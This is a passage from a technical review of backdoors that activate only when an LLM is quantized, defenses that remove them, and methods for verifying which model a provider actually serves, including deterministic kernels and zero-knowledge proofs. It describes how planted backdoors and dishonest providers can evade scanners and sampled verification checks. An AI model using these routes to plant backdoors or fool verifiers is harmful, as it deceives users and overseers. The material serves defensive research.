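The difference in size is too small to help a verifier, because removing a single bit of precision changes the drift far more. The difference in concentration looks more promising, since all three attacked models have higher values than all three clean ones. But three models are too few to set a limit. The clean values range from 16% to 25%, and the comparison leaves out other quantization methods, which may concentrate their errors differently.

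The attacked model's main direction also had little in common with the clean model's. A defender would need a clean copy of the same model to use this difference, and a defender who had one would simply deploy it. The attackers in these tests did not try to hide their effect on activations. Seo and colleagues name attacks that try to hide it as an open problem.

### Removing the backdoor

Seo and colleagues' defense, ReQOR, does not need to know whether a model is infected. It relies on the full-precision model behaving well, which is what the attacker needs it to do in order to pass inspection. ReQOR runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts, finds the main directions of c(x) in each module, and adds the full-precision result back in those directions only:

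f*(x) = f_Q(x) + c(x) · P

The matrix P keeps the part of c(x) that lies in the chosen directions and removes the rest. If c(x) is (0.30, 0.02) and the only chosen direction is the first coordinate, the output changes by (0.30, 0). The correction can be computed from the difference between the two weight matrices, so the full-precision model does not need to stay in memory.

In the three cases in the table above, restoring the top 32 directions per module stopped the planted behavior completely, while restoring 32 random directions left most of it in place. Restoring just one direction per module was enough when it came from c(x), but one taken from the weight errors left the backdoor active in 30% of tests on average. The backdoor thus seems to depend on a small part of the drift that appears on harmless text.

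Yang and colleagues work with the weights instead. They take the difference between the quantized and the original weights,

δ = Q(W) − W

and treat it as a "malicious task vector", a direction in which the model moves from good to bad behavior. Their method, QVec, moves the original weights a little the other way and quantizes again:

W′ = W − αδ

In the four-weight neuron used earlier, int4 rounding stored the weights as 7, −3, 0 and −5 steps. With α = 0.3, the method changes these to 7, −3, 1 and −6. It flips the rounding of weights that were close to the halfway point, about 23% of them if rounding errors are spread evenly. This breaks any arrangement of roundings an attacker made, but it also adds error to weights that nobody tampered with. The neuron's output error grows from 0.14 to 0.26.

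Yang and colleagues report that keyword insertion in the 8-bit Gemma model fell from 93% to 0.07%, and an image classifier's attack success rate fell from 98% to 0.14%. In one 4-bit test, though, needless refusals fell only from 61% to 10%, and in another, removing the backdoor lowered the MMLU score from 38.9% to 31.9%. If the defender has examples of the attack, QVec chooses α by searching for the value that best suppresses it.

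QVec's success is not strong evidence that δ is a special malicious direction, because adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing also removed keyword insertion in both 4-bit tests. This suggests that these backdoors are fragile and that disturbing the rounding is enough to remove them. Honest drift also has structure, with up to a quarter of its energy lying in a single direction in the clean models above.

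Seo and colleagues compared the defenses on the same attacked models. The table shows how often an attack that fine-tunes ordinary weights still produced harmful compliance in Qwen2.5-3B. It also shows the average success rate of a different attack, which plants a few very large weights so that nearby ones round to zero. The QuantGuard defense learns a new rounding direction for each weight.

| Defense | Harmful compliance, fine-tuning attack | Success rate, large-weight attack | Change in MMLU on Qwen2.5-3B, in points |
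|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 68.2% | 0 |
| Random noise | 0.2% | 58.7% | −0.5 |
| QVec | 0.0% | 65.6% | −5.6 |
| QuantGuard | 0.2% | 69.4% | +0.4 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 2.4% | 6.9% | +1.7 |
| ReQOR, all directions | 0.0% | 0.3% | +3.0 |

Random noise, QVec and QuantGuard all defend against the fine-tuning attack but mostly fail against the large-weight attack. This may be because the large weights make the quantization grid so coarse that rounding in a different direction does not recover the lost detail.

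ReQOR has drawbacks too. With all directions, the average model takes 4.90 GiB, compared with 2.81 GiB for the plain quantized model and 9.74 GiB at 32 bits. A 16-bit copy would need about 4.9 GiB, so full repair saves no memory over running the original in bf16. The 32-direction version takes only 2.90 GiB, but in the hardest cases up to about 12% of attempts still succeeded.

### Backdoor scanners on quantized models

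A defender could also scan a model for backdoors. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five scanners on image classifiers with an ordinary backdoor, which is active at any precision and responds to a small white square in the corner of the image. They used one set of images of everyday objects and one of traffic signs. At 32 bits, the scanners found the backdoor in 2 of 10 tests. They found it in none at 8 bits and in one at 4 bits, although it still worked more than 90% of the time.

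Both detections at 32 bits came from Neural Cleanse. This scanner looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier choose a given category, and flags the model if one category needs an unusually small change. For everyday objects at 32 bits, the backdoored category needed a change of size 216, compared with a median of 282. At 8 bits, every category needed a change of exactly 27.9.

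Pandey and Ye attribute this to the uneven surface that rounding creates, but identical values for all categories look more like the result of a search that received no useful signal. The software they used normally converts only fully connected layers to 8 bits, and their network has only one. The model's accuracy did not change, to one decimal place. A defender could probably avoid the problem by converting the 8-bit weights back to floating point before scanning, as Pandey and Ye did to simulate 4-bit quantization. The study is weak evidence that quantization hides backdoors in general, since it covers one attack and one network, and four of the five scanners found nothing even at full precision.

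A scanner tested at full precision may fail on the quantized file people run. For an ordinary backdoor, the defender can scan the original model instead. But a quantization-conditioned backdoor is inactive in the original, so the defender has to examine the quantized version, where these scanners are least reliable.

### What honest quantization changes

Safety tests might also miss unintended changes. Seo and colleagues ran clean versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B through the same 150 harmful requests at full precision and in three quantized formats. Compliance stayed between 0.7% and 2%, and no format differed from the original by more than one request. MMLU scores fell by up to 2.6 points after quantization. This evidence suggests that quantization without tampering reduces a model's ability somewhat but barely affects how often it complies with harmful requests.

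However, the test is too small to rule out a modest effect. A model with a true compliance rate of 2%, three times Gemma's measured rate at full precision, would comply with at most one of 150 requests in about a fifth of such tests. Changes that cancel out may also not show in the totals. The model may comply with one request before quantization and a different one after, and near-ties between tokens make such swaps likely. To detect them, a tester has to compare the two models request by request, with several samples of each.

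Some conversions break the model without any tampering. Liu and Tsai cite a 2026 study by Patodiya that ran 327 GGUF files and found official builds with defects that gave no warning. Pandey and Ye's 4-bit rounding lowered the traffic-sign classifier's accuracy from 96.0% to 95.6%, but lowered the everyday-object classifier's from 90.8% to 52.7%. The two classifiers had the same network design and were quantized with the same method, so a test of one quantized model does not show that the same conversion is safe for another.

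## Making integer-quantized inference reproduce exactly

Liu and Tsai rebuilt quantized files byte for byte once they fixed each tensor's format and one compiler setting. A provider and a verifier can try the same approach when they run a model. If they remove the runtime noise, an honest provider's numbers match the verifier's in every bit, so the verifier needs no tolerance and can count any mismatch. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service whose answers other parties can rerun and dispute, calls for bit-level reproducibility so that an equality check can settle disputes.

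### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines got its 1,000 identical answers with batch-invariant kernels, whose order of addition does not depend on the batch size. Only normalization, matrix multiplication and attention need these kernels, because only these operations add up many numbers. For matrix multiplication, the software normally picks a different kernel for each batch size. The batch-invariant version uses one configuration for all batch sizes and runs about 20% slower than Nvidia's library.

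Attention is harder because it sums over all earlier tokens, and software splits a long sum among several cores. Four cores would each get 250 of 1,000 tokens, and a different number of cores would change the size of the parts. Thinking Machines fixes that size instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. The kernel also lays out new and cached tokens in the same way, so the result for the 1,000th token does not depend on whether the other 999 came from the KV cache, a property a verifier needs for replay.

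In a test with Qwen3-8B, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, 62% longer than ordinary vLLM. The developers of SGLang, another open-source serving program, soon built on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster attention kernels. In 50 trials, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs for the same input, while the deterministic mode always gave one. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, so it can repeat answers at temperatures above zero. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging, and it did not yet support mixture-of-experts models or models split across more than two chips.

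vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta, but support has grown since then. Earlier documentation required one of Nvidia's H-series or B-series chips, while the current page adds older Nvidia chips such as the A100, as well as AMD and Intel hardware. The models vLLM's developers have tested include mixture-of-experts models, 4-bit AWQ versions of two Qwen3 models and an fp8 version of a third. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, DeepSeek reported in April 2026 that the batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models add little overhead.

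*LLM-42* (2026) uses the ordinary fast kernels to generate some tokens, then recomputes those tokens with the same model in a pass of fixed size. The server releases only the tokens that match, and after a mismatch it goes back to the last verified token. Only requests that need a reproducible answer go through the second pass.

### The same model on another chip

Batch-invariant kernels give identical results only when the chip type and software version stay the same. *BlockLock* (2026) therefore guarantees identical bits only within a single deployment, and treats an A100 and an H100 as two deployments.

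Part of the difference comes from the hardware. Nvidia's chips do most matrix multiplication in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products in an order built into the chip. This order and the rounding change between chip generations. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) avoid tensor cores in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. Their kernels read 16-bit weights but do the sums in fp32, with an instruction whose rounding a public standard specifies exactly. The order of additions depends only on the matrix shapes.

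These kernels produced bit-identical outputs on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven test cases. With Nvidia's own library, also in fp32, no case matched on all three chips. The kernels cover only the linear layers, where the model multiplies activations by weights. Attention and normalization still ran on ordinary software, so the guarantee does not extend to the whole model.

A provider can also keep its kernels unchanged and record everything that determines their rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* lists the chip model, the exact weights, how the model is split across chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes from step to step, and recording it takes one integer per step. The verifier does not need the same chip. A program running on ordinary processors reproduced the intermediate values that four kinds of Nvidia chip compute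 for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, and every value compared matched bit for bit.

These experiments also included a quantized model whose results could not be reproduced from any record. vLLM has two kernels for 4-bit GPTQ weights, and in the older one several cores add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Qwen3-8B gave different log probabilities on repeated runs with this kernel and identical ones with the newer kernel. A provider can therefore declare its exact GPTQ file and still produce results that nobody, including the provider, can repeat.

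### Why integer sums do not depend on order

Formats such as GPTQ and AWQ usually store only the weights as integers, and the chip converts them back to floating point before multiplying. If the activations are integers too, the chip can do the whole sum in integers. For a layer with int8 weights W and int8 activations A, the output is

Y = (A · Wᵀ) · s_a · s_w

where s_a and s_w are the scales of the activations and the weights. The software computes one s_a for each token as it runs, and the model file stores one s_w for each output of the layer.

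Take the four-weight neuron again. Its weights (0.82, −0.31, 0.05, −0.64) have an int8 scale of 0.006457 and become 127, −48, 8 and −99. Its inputs (1.2, 0.7, −3.0, 0.4) have a scale of 0.02362 and become 51, 30, −127 and 17. The sum is

6,477 − 1,440 − 1,016 − 1,683 = 2,338

and it comes to 2,338 in any order, because adding whole numbers involves no rounding. The chip then has to multiply by the two scales, which does involve rounding. If it keeps four significant digits, the order matters:

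- Multiplying by s_a first gives 55.22, and then by s_w gives 0.3566.
- Multiplying the two scales together first gives 0.0001525, and then 2,338 times that gives 0.3565.

Both are correct ways to compute the output, and two kernels may use different ones.

The sum is exact only if it fits into the 32-bit integer that holds it. In the models that Chen tested, the largest possible product is 128 × 127 = 16,256, so up to 132,104 products always fit, and the longest sums have 12,288. The next step converts the total to fp32, which represents every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, exactly. The largest total Chen observed was 2.4 million, but a sum of 12,288 products could reach about 200 million, so the conversion was exact for the tested prompts but is not guaranteed to be exact for every input.

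The argument also depends on the processor. Some Intel instructions first add pairs of products in 16 bits and cap sums that are too large, so Chen does not extend the argument to them.

### Where the two kernels part

In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen swapped one int8 kernel in vLLM for another and got different text for all 64 prompts. One kernel uses CUTLASS, Nvidia's library of matrix code, and the other uses the compiler Triton. To find where they diverge, Chen recorded the int8 inputs of every linear layer in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights and gave both kernels the same inputs. Their outputs were identical in only 8 of 196 layers of the smaller model and 10 of 252 layers of the larger one. No output differed by more than one bf16 step, and only about 5 in a million differed at all.

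Since the integer sums cannot differ, the differences must come from the rescaling. The low rate fits this explanation. Both kernels rescale in fp32 and then round to bf16, and one bf16 step covers 65,536 fp32 steps. A difference of one fp32 step therefore changes the rounded result about once in 65,536 cases, or 15 times in a million.

A mismatch rate of five in a million is still enough to change the text. The smaller model's linear layers produce 573,440 numbers per token, so about three differ at every token, and each can affect all later layers and tokens.

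The outputs of Chen's fp8 kernels differed more often as sums got longer, and a growing share of those differences exceeded one step. In a similar int8 test with random numbers, only 18 of about 3.7 million outputs differed, with no visible increase as sums grew from 512 to 32,768 terms.

### Power-of-two scales

Multiplying a decimal number by 0.01 moves the decimal point and keeps every digit. Computers store floating-point numbers in binary, where multiplying by a power of two similarly changes the exponent and leaves the mantissa unchanged. If s_w is a power of two, the chip can therefore multiply by it before or after any rounding and get the same result.

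In the decimal example, 0.01 stands in for the power of two. With s_w = 0.01, the weights become 82, −31, 5 and −64, and the sum is 1,529. Multiplying the sum by s_a = 0.02362 gives 36.11, and multiplying that by s_w gives 0.3611. Multiplying the two scales first gives 0.0002362, and multiplying that by the sum also gives 0.3611. The activation scale can stay as it is, because only one of the two multiplications rounds. Both kernels then round the same fp32 number to bf16.

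Power-of-two scales guarantee bitwise equality, but only for ordinary numbers. The guarantee fails for subnormal numbers, which in fp32 are those below about 10⁻³⁸ in magnitude, because the format stores them with fewer digits. If a format could store nothing finer than 0.0001, for example, scaling 55.22 down to 0.005522 would leave 0.0055, and scaling it back up would not restore the lost digits. The guarantee can also fail for very large numbers, because one order of multiplication may overflow to infinity while the other does not. Chen confirmed the failure for subnormal numbers in separate tests. Typical activations should be far from both limits, and no output in the layer tests was infinite, but Chen did not count subnormal ones.

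In the first study, Chen changed every weight scale in the model file to the nearest power of two, and the two kernels then produced identical text. But the model's perplexity rose by 157%, making it impractical to use. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) traced almost all of this increase to mistakenly combining the new scales with the old integer weights. In the example, keeping the weights 127, −48, 8 and −99 but changing their scale to 0.01 gives an output of 0.55 instead of 0.36.

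The correct method is to go back to the bf16 weights, pick a power-of-two scale for each output, and round the weights again with that scale. The results below are for three sizes of Qwen3, and each text comparison covers 8 prompts with 64 tokens per answer at temperature zero.

| Weights in the model | Identical layers, original scales | Identical layers, power-of-two scales | Identical texts, original scales | Identical texts, power-of-two scales | Change in perplexity |
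|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 8 of 196 | 196 of 196 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.32% |
| 8 billion | 10 of 252 | 252 of 252 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | −0.28% |
| 14 billion | not measured | not measured | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.48% |

The changes in perplexity are close to the measurement error, and only the largest model's change is clearly different from zero. On the smallest model, the speed of reading prompts changed by −9.6% to +1.4%, and the speed of generating text changed by less than 2%.

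A power-of-two scale can be up to 41% larger than the ideal scale, which makes the grid coarser, or up to 29% smaller, which cuts off the largest weights. Chen expected cutting off weights to do more harm and also built a version that always rounds the scale up, but that version was slightly worse, at +0.54%.

### Tolerance checks against known faults

Without power-of-two scales, a test of whether two kernels agree must allow a difference of one bf16 step, because correct kernels differ by that much. *The Integer Alibi* proposed seven checks for deciding whether two kernels are interchangeable, including one with this tolerance. But Chen ran the checks only on kernels that were presumably correct, so they may be unable to detect a faulty one.

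For the second study, Chen wrote a reference version of the int8 calculation and put known faults into it. The inputs came from all 196 linear layers of the smallest model. Most faults affected one output, 1% of outputs, or all of them. Chen tried each fault with the original scales and with power-of-two scales.

| Fault | Cases | Cases in which the output changed | Cases flagged by any check |
|---|---|---|---|
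| Scales rounded to bf16 before use | 1,176 | 439 | 0 |
| Extra bf16 rounding between the two multiplications | 1,176 | 448 | 0 |
| Scales multiplied together first | 1,176 | 205 | 0 |
| Output cut off instead of rounded | 1,176 | 972 | 494 |
| Sum too large for 32 bits | 392 | 392 | 392 |
| Sum above 2²⁴ | 392 | 392 | 392 |
| The two sides get different inputs | 1,176 | 984 | 1,176 |
| No fault | 392 | 0 | 0 |

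The checks also missed every case of another fault, in which the kernel applies the weight scale inside the sum, making the sum floating-point. In total, they missed four of the five rescaling faults in all 4,704 cases, even when the fault affected every output.

No tolerance can separate the five rescaling faults from permitted differences, because none of the faults ever moved an output by more than one bf16 step, and one step is the smallest tolerance that accepts correct kernels. The third fault in the table is hardly a fault, since multiplying the scales first is one of the two legitimate orders in the neuron example.

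With power-of-two scales, the verifier can require exact equality. This check caught the cut-off fault in all 494 cases where it changed the output. With the original scales, the same fault changed the output in 478 cases and the checks caught none of them. Rounding power-of-two scales to bf16 introduces no error, because bf16 stores them exactly.

The checks flagged none of the 392 fault-free cases, but this is weak evidence about false alarms because both sides did exactly the same calculation. The earlier comparison of CUTLASS and Triton is better evidence. The two stayed within one step of each other at all 448 layers, although Chen had chosen the tolerance from that result.

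The paper also gives false positive rates of 56% and 11% for two of the checks. These rates count real faults that a check caught although Chen had predicted it would miss them, not false alarms on honest runs. Chen wrote down the predictions in advance and corrected three after a trial on two layers, and the full run then matched all of them. The headline claim of "zero false negatives" therefore means that the checks missed only the faults Chen expected them to miss.

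Chen withdrew the claim that the checks can establish whether two kernels are interchangeable. The checks still reliably show whether both sides had the same inputs, whether the sums fit, and whether the outputs are within one step of each other. This gives a verifier little assurance, because one-step differences were enough to change all 64 texts.

### What provider and verifier have to agree on

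A permitted int8 model can be easier to verify than a bf16 model. The linear layers of a bf16 model match only if both sides use the same kernel on the same kind of chip or accept slower arithmetic. Two independently written int8 kernels matched when they used power-of-two scales, which raised perplexity by about half a percent or less.

Exact matching would also make other changes easier to find. A light fine-tune of the int8 model may stay within a tolerance for thousands of tokens, but it changes many integer sums at every token, so an equality check on the activations should detect it almost immediately. Following *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification*, the provider could send a hash of the last activation of a long text, since that activation depends on nearly everything computed before it. If a provider misreports one request in 1,000, checking 3,200 random requests has a 96% chance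 of finding at least one misreported request. Because the check has no tolerance, an honest provider cannot fail by exceeding one.

Exact reproduction works only if both sides use the same integers and scales, so the provider has to declare its exact file, for example by a hash. When Chen first tried to rebuild the original int8 file, 6.4% of the weights came out different because the software that made the file had divided the weights by their scales in bf16, while Chen had divided in fp32.

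Both sides also have to round the activations the same way while the model runs. Chen's two kernels shared the code for this step, so the tests do not show what happens when providers write their own.

Attention, normalization and the final layer must also match, because they still use floating point and their noise can change the integers when the software rounds the activations. When Chen compared vLLM with SGLang, only 1 of 8 texts matched, even with power-of-two scales. With one kernel and the first, damaged version of the power-of-two model, replaying the text in a single pass still changed the preferred token at 2.9% of positions, down from 8.6%. Chen could not find the cause and did not repeat the test with the corrected model.

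Until someone does, a verifier would have to generate the text again token by token, which loses the speed advantage of replay, or add an attention kernel like the one from Thinking Machines. Neither of Chen's studies tried this combination, and all their measurements come from a single RTX 4090 and one family of models. Integer sums should be the same on any chip and at any batch size, but Chen did not vary either.

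An exact check does not reveal why results differ, and the cause can be trivial. Llama 3.2's chat template puts the current date into the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests that continued past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different results on different chips for this reason alone, until they fixed the date. A verifier who treated every mismatch as cheating would have wrongly accused a provider that ran the prompt on a different day. An equality check is enough on a single fixed setup, but Karvonen and colleagues expect verifiers to still need statistical tests wherever providers use different chips and software.

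## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

An equality check requires rerunning the model, which customers of a closed model cannot do because they do not have the weights. The provider can instead compute a cryptographic proof that the reply came from the weights it publicly committed to. Customers can check this proof without seeing the weights. Alternatively, the provider can run the model on a chip that certifies which software it has loaded.

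### What FlashProve proves

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype. Its own team built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples of what it should catch: a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and an attacker who alters the reply on its way to the customer. A check has three steps:

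1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a kind of fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them.
2. After answering a request, the provider computes a proof for that reply. The proof is a zkSNARK, which is short, quick to check, and reveals nothing about the secret inputs.
3. The customer runs a verification program on the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof. The check fails if the reply does not follow from the committed model.

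FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), it handles at most 1,024 tokens per request and works only with mixture-of-experts models. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights.

Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that a valid proof applies only to the token positions selected for checking, which is less than a customer might assume. The main benchmark checked one generated token per request. Checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to speed, so a customer has little reason to accept partial checking.

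The commitment also has to come from someone the customer trusts. A provider that advertises a 16-bit model could commit to a 4-bit copy, and every proof would pass, because the proof ties the reply to the commitment, not to the advertisement. A provider could even commit to weights that are mostly zeros, so that a nominally huge model needs little computation, as Gong, Liu and Li describe in their 2026 paper on the Hollow-LLM attack. An evaluator could vouch for the commitment after testing the model against it.

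### Why the proof uses whole numbers

Proof systems can avoid repeating a computation by checking it at random points. A textbook example is the product of two matrices. Suppose a provider claims that

A · W = Y, with A = (1 2; 3 1), W = (2 0; 1 3) and Y = (4 6; 7 3)

where a semicolon separates the rows. After the provider has fixed Y, the verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 5), and compares Y·r with A·(W·r). Both are (34, 22). If the provider had written 7 instead of 6, the first entry of Y·r would be 39, and the check would fail. For large matrices, this takes far less work than multiplying them, and when the random numbers come from a large enough range, a wrong Y almost never passes.

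FlashProve's protocol is much more complicated because the customer must not learn W, but the example shows why rounding is a problem. In floating point, A·(W·r) and Y·r would differ in the last digits even for an honest provider, and the verifier would need a tolerance again. In integer arithmetic the two sides are equal, so these systems usually prove an integer version of the model. FlashProve used an integer version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, built from 4-bit weights that a third party had published. The model has about 400 billion weights, of which roughly 17 billion are active for each token.

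### What a proof costs

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the following measurements for Maverick.

| Step | Measurement |
|---|---|
| One-time commitment | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Commitment download for the customer | 6.5 MB |
| Computing proofs on one H100 with 24 processor cores | about 110 tokens per second |
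| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof on 24 processor threads | about 17 seconds |
| Checking a proof on one thread | about 21 seconds |
| Graphics-chip time compared with vLLM | about 72 times, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

A proof takes up about 18,000 bytes per token, over 2,000 times as much as a TOPLOC fingerprint. Checking a proof with 24 threads is barely faster than with one, so a customer with many proofs would do better to check several at once, one per thread, if memory allows.

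The commitment keeps the weights secret for about 16 million requests, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explains why commitments of this type have such a limit. The provider stores the weights in an encoded form, and each proof reveals a few positions of the code. Anyone who collects enough positions can decode the weights, just as 128 points determine the polynomial in a TOPLOC fingerprint. The limit hardly matters at FlashProve's speed, because one H100 would need almost five years to compute 16 million full-length proofs.

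The slowdown of 72 to 94 times compares proving only with prompt processing, in which the model reads a finished text in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues found that generating text takes three to five times as long as reading it, though they measured other models. If that holds for Maverick, proving takes about 15 to 30 times as long as generating the same number of tokens, which is still too slow for every reply. A provider that proved one reply in 100, chosen by the customer after it arrives, would take slightly less time to compute the proof than to process all 100 replies as prompts.

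VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's report on Anthropic's technical report. FlashProve would take about nine seconds. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code. *Sable* (2026), another new proof system for exact integer inference, proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens with 134.8 MiB of data, which one processor core checks in 19 seconds. Per active weight and token, *Sable* and FlashProve take about the same time on models without experts, but *Sable* takes 6 to 11 times as long on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

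The customer also relies on the verification program. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol accepts only valid claims and keeps the weights secret. These guarantees cover a slow verifier written in Lean. A faster C++ verifier has agreed with it on every test proof, but nobody has proved it correct. Help Net Security adds that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code might not describe exactly the same system, and people have to compare them by hand.

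### Why none of 192 ordinary replies matched

Ticong reports a test of 192 stored replies generated by conventional floating-point software. The researchers scored each reply with the integer model, without computing full proofs. Every reply contained at least one token that the integer model did not rank first, so all 192 would have failed under the strict rule.

This is not evidence of cheating, since quantization drift would be expected to produce about the same result. A reply fails if even one token differs. If the replies were 200 tokens long and the two versions agreed independently on 99% of tokens, about 13% of replies would match completely. At 97% agreement, only 0.2% would. The actual agreement could easily be lower. Lim and Yong's *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) gives proofs for a similar integer version of a model, and Song reports that this version's top-ranked tokens agree with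 those of the fp32 original only about 85% of the time.

An honest provider therefore has to serve the integer model itself, because it can't serve Maverick in the usual way and prove the integer version afterward. The customer gets openly declared 4-bit weights and any loss of quality they cause. The provider also needs software that generates text quickly in exact integer arithmetic. Chen's matching int8 kernels suggest that this is feasible for the linear layers, but the rest of the model has to be exact too. The provider could also draft a reply with fast floating-point software and have the integer model replace every token that differs, as in speculative decoding. Random sampling is possible only if a fixed seed determines each choice.

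For a customer who accepts quantization, the strict rule, like an equality check on int8 activations, leaves no tolerance that could hide another change. If a light fine-tune changes the top-ranked token at any checked position, the provider cannot prove the reply. Otherwise, the customer gets exactly the text the committed model would have written. A provider can forge activation fingerprints for text written under a hidden instruction, but it cannot prove that text under the strict rule where the instruction changes a top-ranked token.

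### The looser scoring rule

FlashProve also offers a policy for replies that the strict rule would reject. This policy accepts tokens other than the top-ranked one, within limits that must be configured. Ticong notes that passing this policy "does not establish how the text was generated".

As a hypothetical rule, the policy could accept any token whose logit is within a fixed distance of the highest one. Karvonen and colleagues found that with 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B, about one token in 100 fell more than 1.35 below the bf16 reference's choice. A limit of 1.35 would therefore reject most honest 200-token replies, since they usually contain at least one such token. It would also let a provider choose any token at least a quarter as likely as the favorite. Accepting nearly all honest replies would require a much wider limit, which would let the provider steer many more words.

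The proof is still exact under this policy because it correctly shows how the integer model scores the reply. The tolerance applies to which scores are accepted, so some other change to the model can also pass.

A provider that proves every reply saves little by using a cheaper model, though. If generating a reply costs three to five times as much as reading it, and proving it costs 72 to 94 times as much as reading it, generation is only 3% to 7% of the total cost. The looser rule mainly helps a provider that wants to influence the text. A provider that proves only a few replies again has a financial motive to use a cheaper model.

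### Proving floating-point runs

FlashProve-Next, also from November 2026, tries to prove what the provider's ordinary software computed, without using an integer version. The preprint is by Song, an independent researcher who was not on the FlashProve team, and it has not been peer-reviewed. Song objects that an honest provider using an integer version will sometimes be unable to produce a proof. Success depends on hidden values inside the model, so each failure also leaks a little information about them.

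In this system, the commitment covers the weights exactly as the provider deploys them, along with the number formats, the hidden prompts, the sampling key and a set of rounding limits. The serving software runs as usual while added code records the values that pass between operations. After the reply is finished, the provider commits to these records and proves that a random sample of operations was correct. For each sampled operation, the proof recomputes the output from the recorded inputs and requires, for nearly all types of operation,

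|v̂ᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ rᵢ

for every entry i, where v̂ᵢ is the recomputed value, vᵢ the recorded one, and rᵢ the rounding limit. TAO's theoretical limits work in much the same way. Because each check starts from the recorded inputs, errors from earlier layers do not count against it.

In the four-weight neuron used earlier, storing the output of 0.361 in bf16 may change it by up to 0.0014. Rounding the weights to fp8 gives 0.354, an error of about 5 times that limit. The error is about 3 times the limit for int8 and 100 times for int4.

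An fp8 copy is thus detectable in principle, but its errors are much closer to the limit than those of an int4 copy. Song simulated fp8 on a model with only 0.6 billion weights. The fp8 errors, measured as multiples of the limit, overlapped with those from skipping layers, so their size alone does not show which shortcut a provider took. Checks placed only at the boundaries between layers mostly missed fp8. A plausible reason is that the limit for a whole layer has to allow for the rounding in every operation inside it, and that allowance can hide a small excess in each one.

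The system therefore checks individual matrix products. When Song quantized all of them, the operations outside their limits made up 68% of the model's computation. A further rule also counts operations that depend on one of these, up to three steps back, which raised the share to 100%.

### How much bad computation gets through

The proof covers only a sample, so it guarantees only that the share of bad computation is below a threshold. If a share σ of the computation is bad, k random samples all miss it with probability

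(1 − σ)ᵏ

At the default threshold of 50%, seven samples would give a 99% chance of detection. FlashProve-Next uses 105 because a hash of the provider's own records determines the sample, so a dishonest provider can change a random value in the records and draw again until it gets a favorable sample. Song assumes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the chance that any succeeds to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰, which requires a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁴ per attempt. The proof draws separate samples for reading the prompt, generating the reply and choosing its tokens, which triples the number of samples.

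| Threshold for bad computation and wrong tokens | Samples | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

A provider that draws its own samples can exploit this. It could write the reply with a 4-bit copy and then run the declared model over the finished text in one pass. All the recorded computation would be correct, so only the check on the tokens could detect the substitution. Karvonen and colleagues found that 4-bit weights changed about 7% of the tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, a random sample of 105 tokens would miss every changed token about once in 2,000 attempts. The provider could easily make that many attempts unless each one takes a lot of computation.

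Song argues that recomputing valid records afterward takes at least as much computation as honest service. But a model can read a finished text in one pass faster than it can generate it. A provider that generated text with a 4-bit copy and computed the records afterward would therefore save a modest amount, and it could save more with a smaller model that agrees with the declared one on most tokens. With a trillion attempts, a provider could hide a mismatch of about 23%. Song also describes a mode in which an outside source supplies the random seed after the provider has committed to its records. This mode gives the provider far less opportunity to retry and needs only 153 samples.

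A provider could also skip some computation without exceeding the rounding limits. In long texts, attention gives most earlier tokens very little weight, and leaving those out changes the output less than bf16 rounding does. Song estimated that a provider that knew exactly which tokens to drop could save 12–15% of the computation on Qwen3-4B with a context of 4,000 tokens, and 34–55% with 16,000 to 32,000. Recording one additional value per attention step reduced these savings to 6–8% and 19–37%. Song excludes this kind of cheating from the guarantee, arguing that any tolerance wide enough for honest bf16 runs has to allow it.

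### The evidence so far

Song measured honest runs of five models, including one in fp8 and one in a 4-bit floating-point format. None of about 1.85 million matrix and expert blocks exceeded its limit, which is good evidence for the limits on the chip tested. But these measurements alone are consistent with a false rejection rate of up to about 1.6 per million blocks, and each proof checks hundreds of blocks. Song aims for at most one failed proof in about a million honest replies, and therefore also relies on the argument that kernels which respect their rounding limits can never fail.

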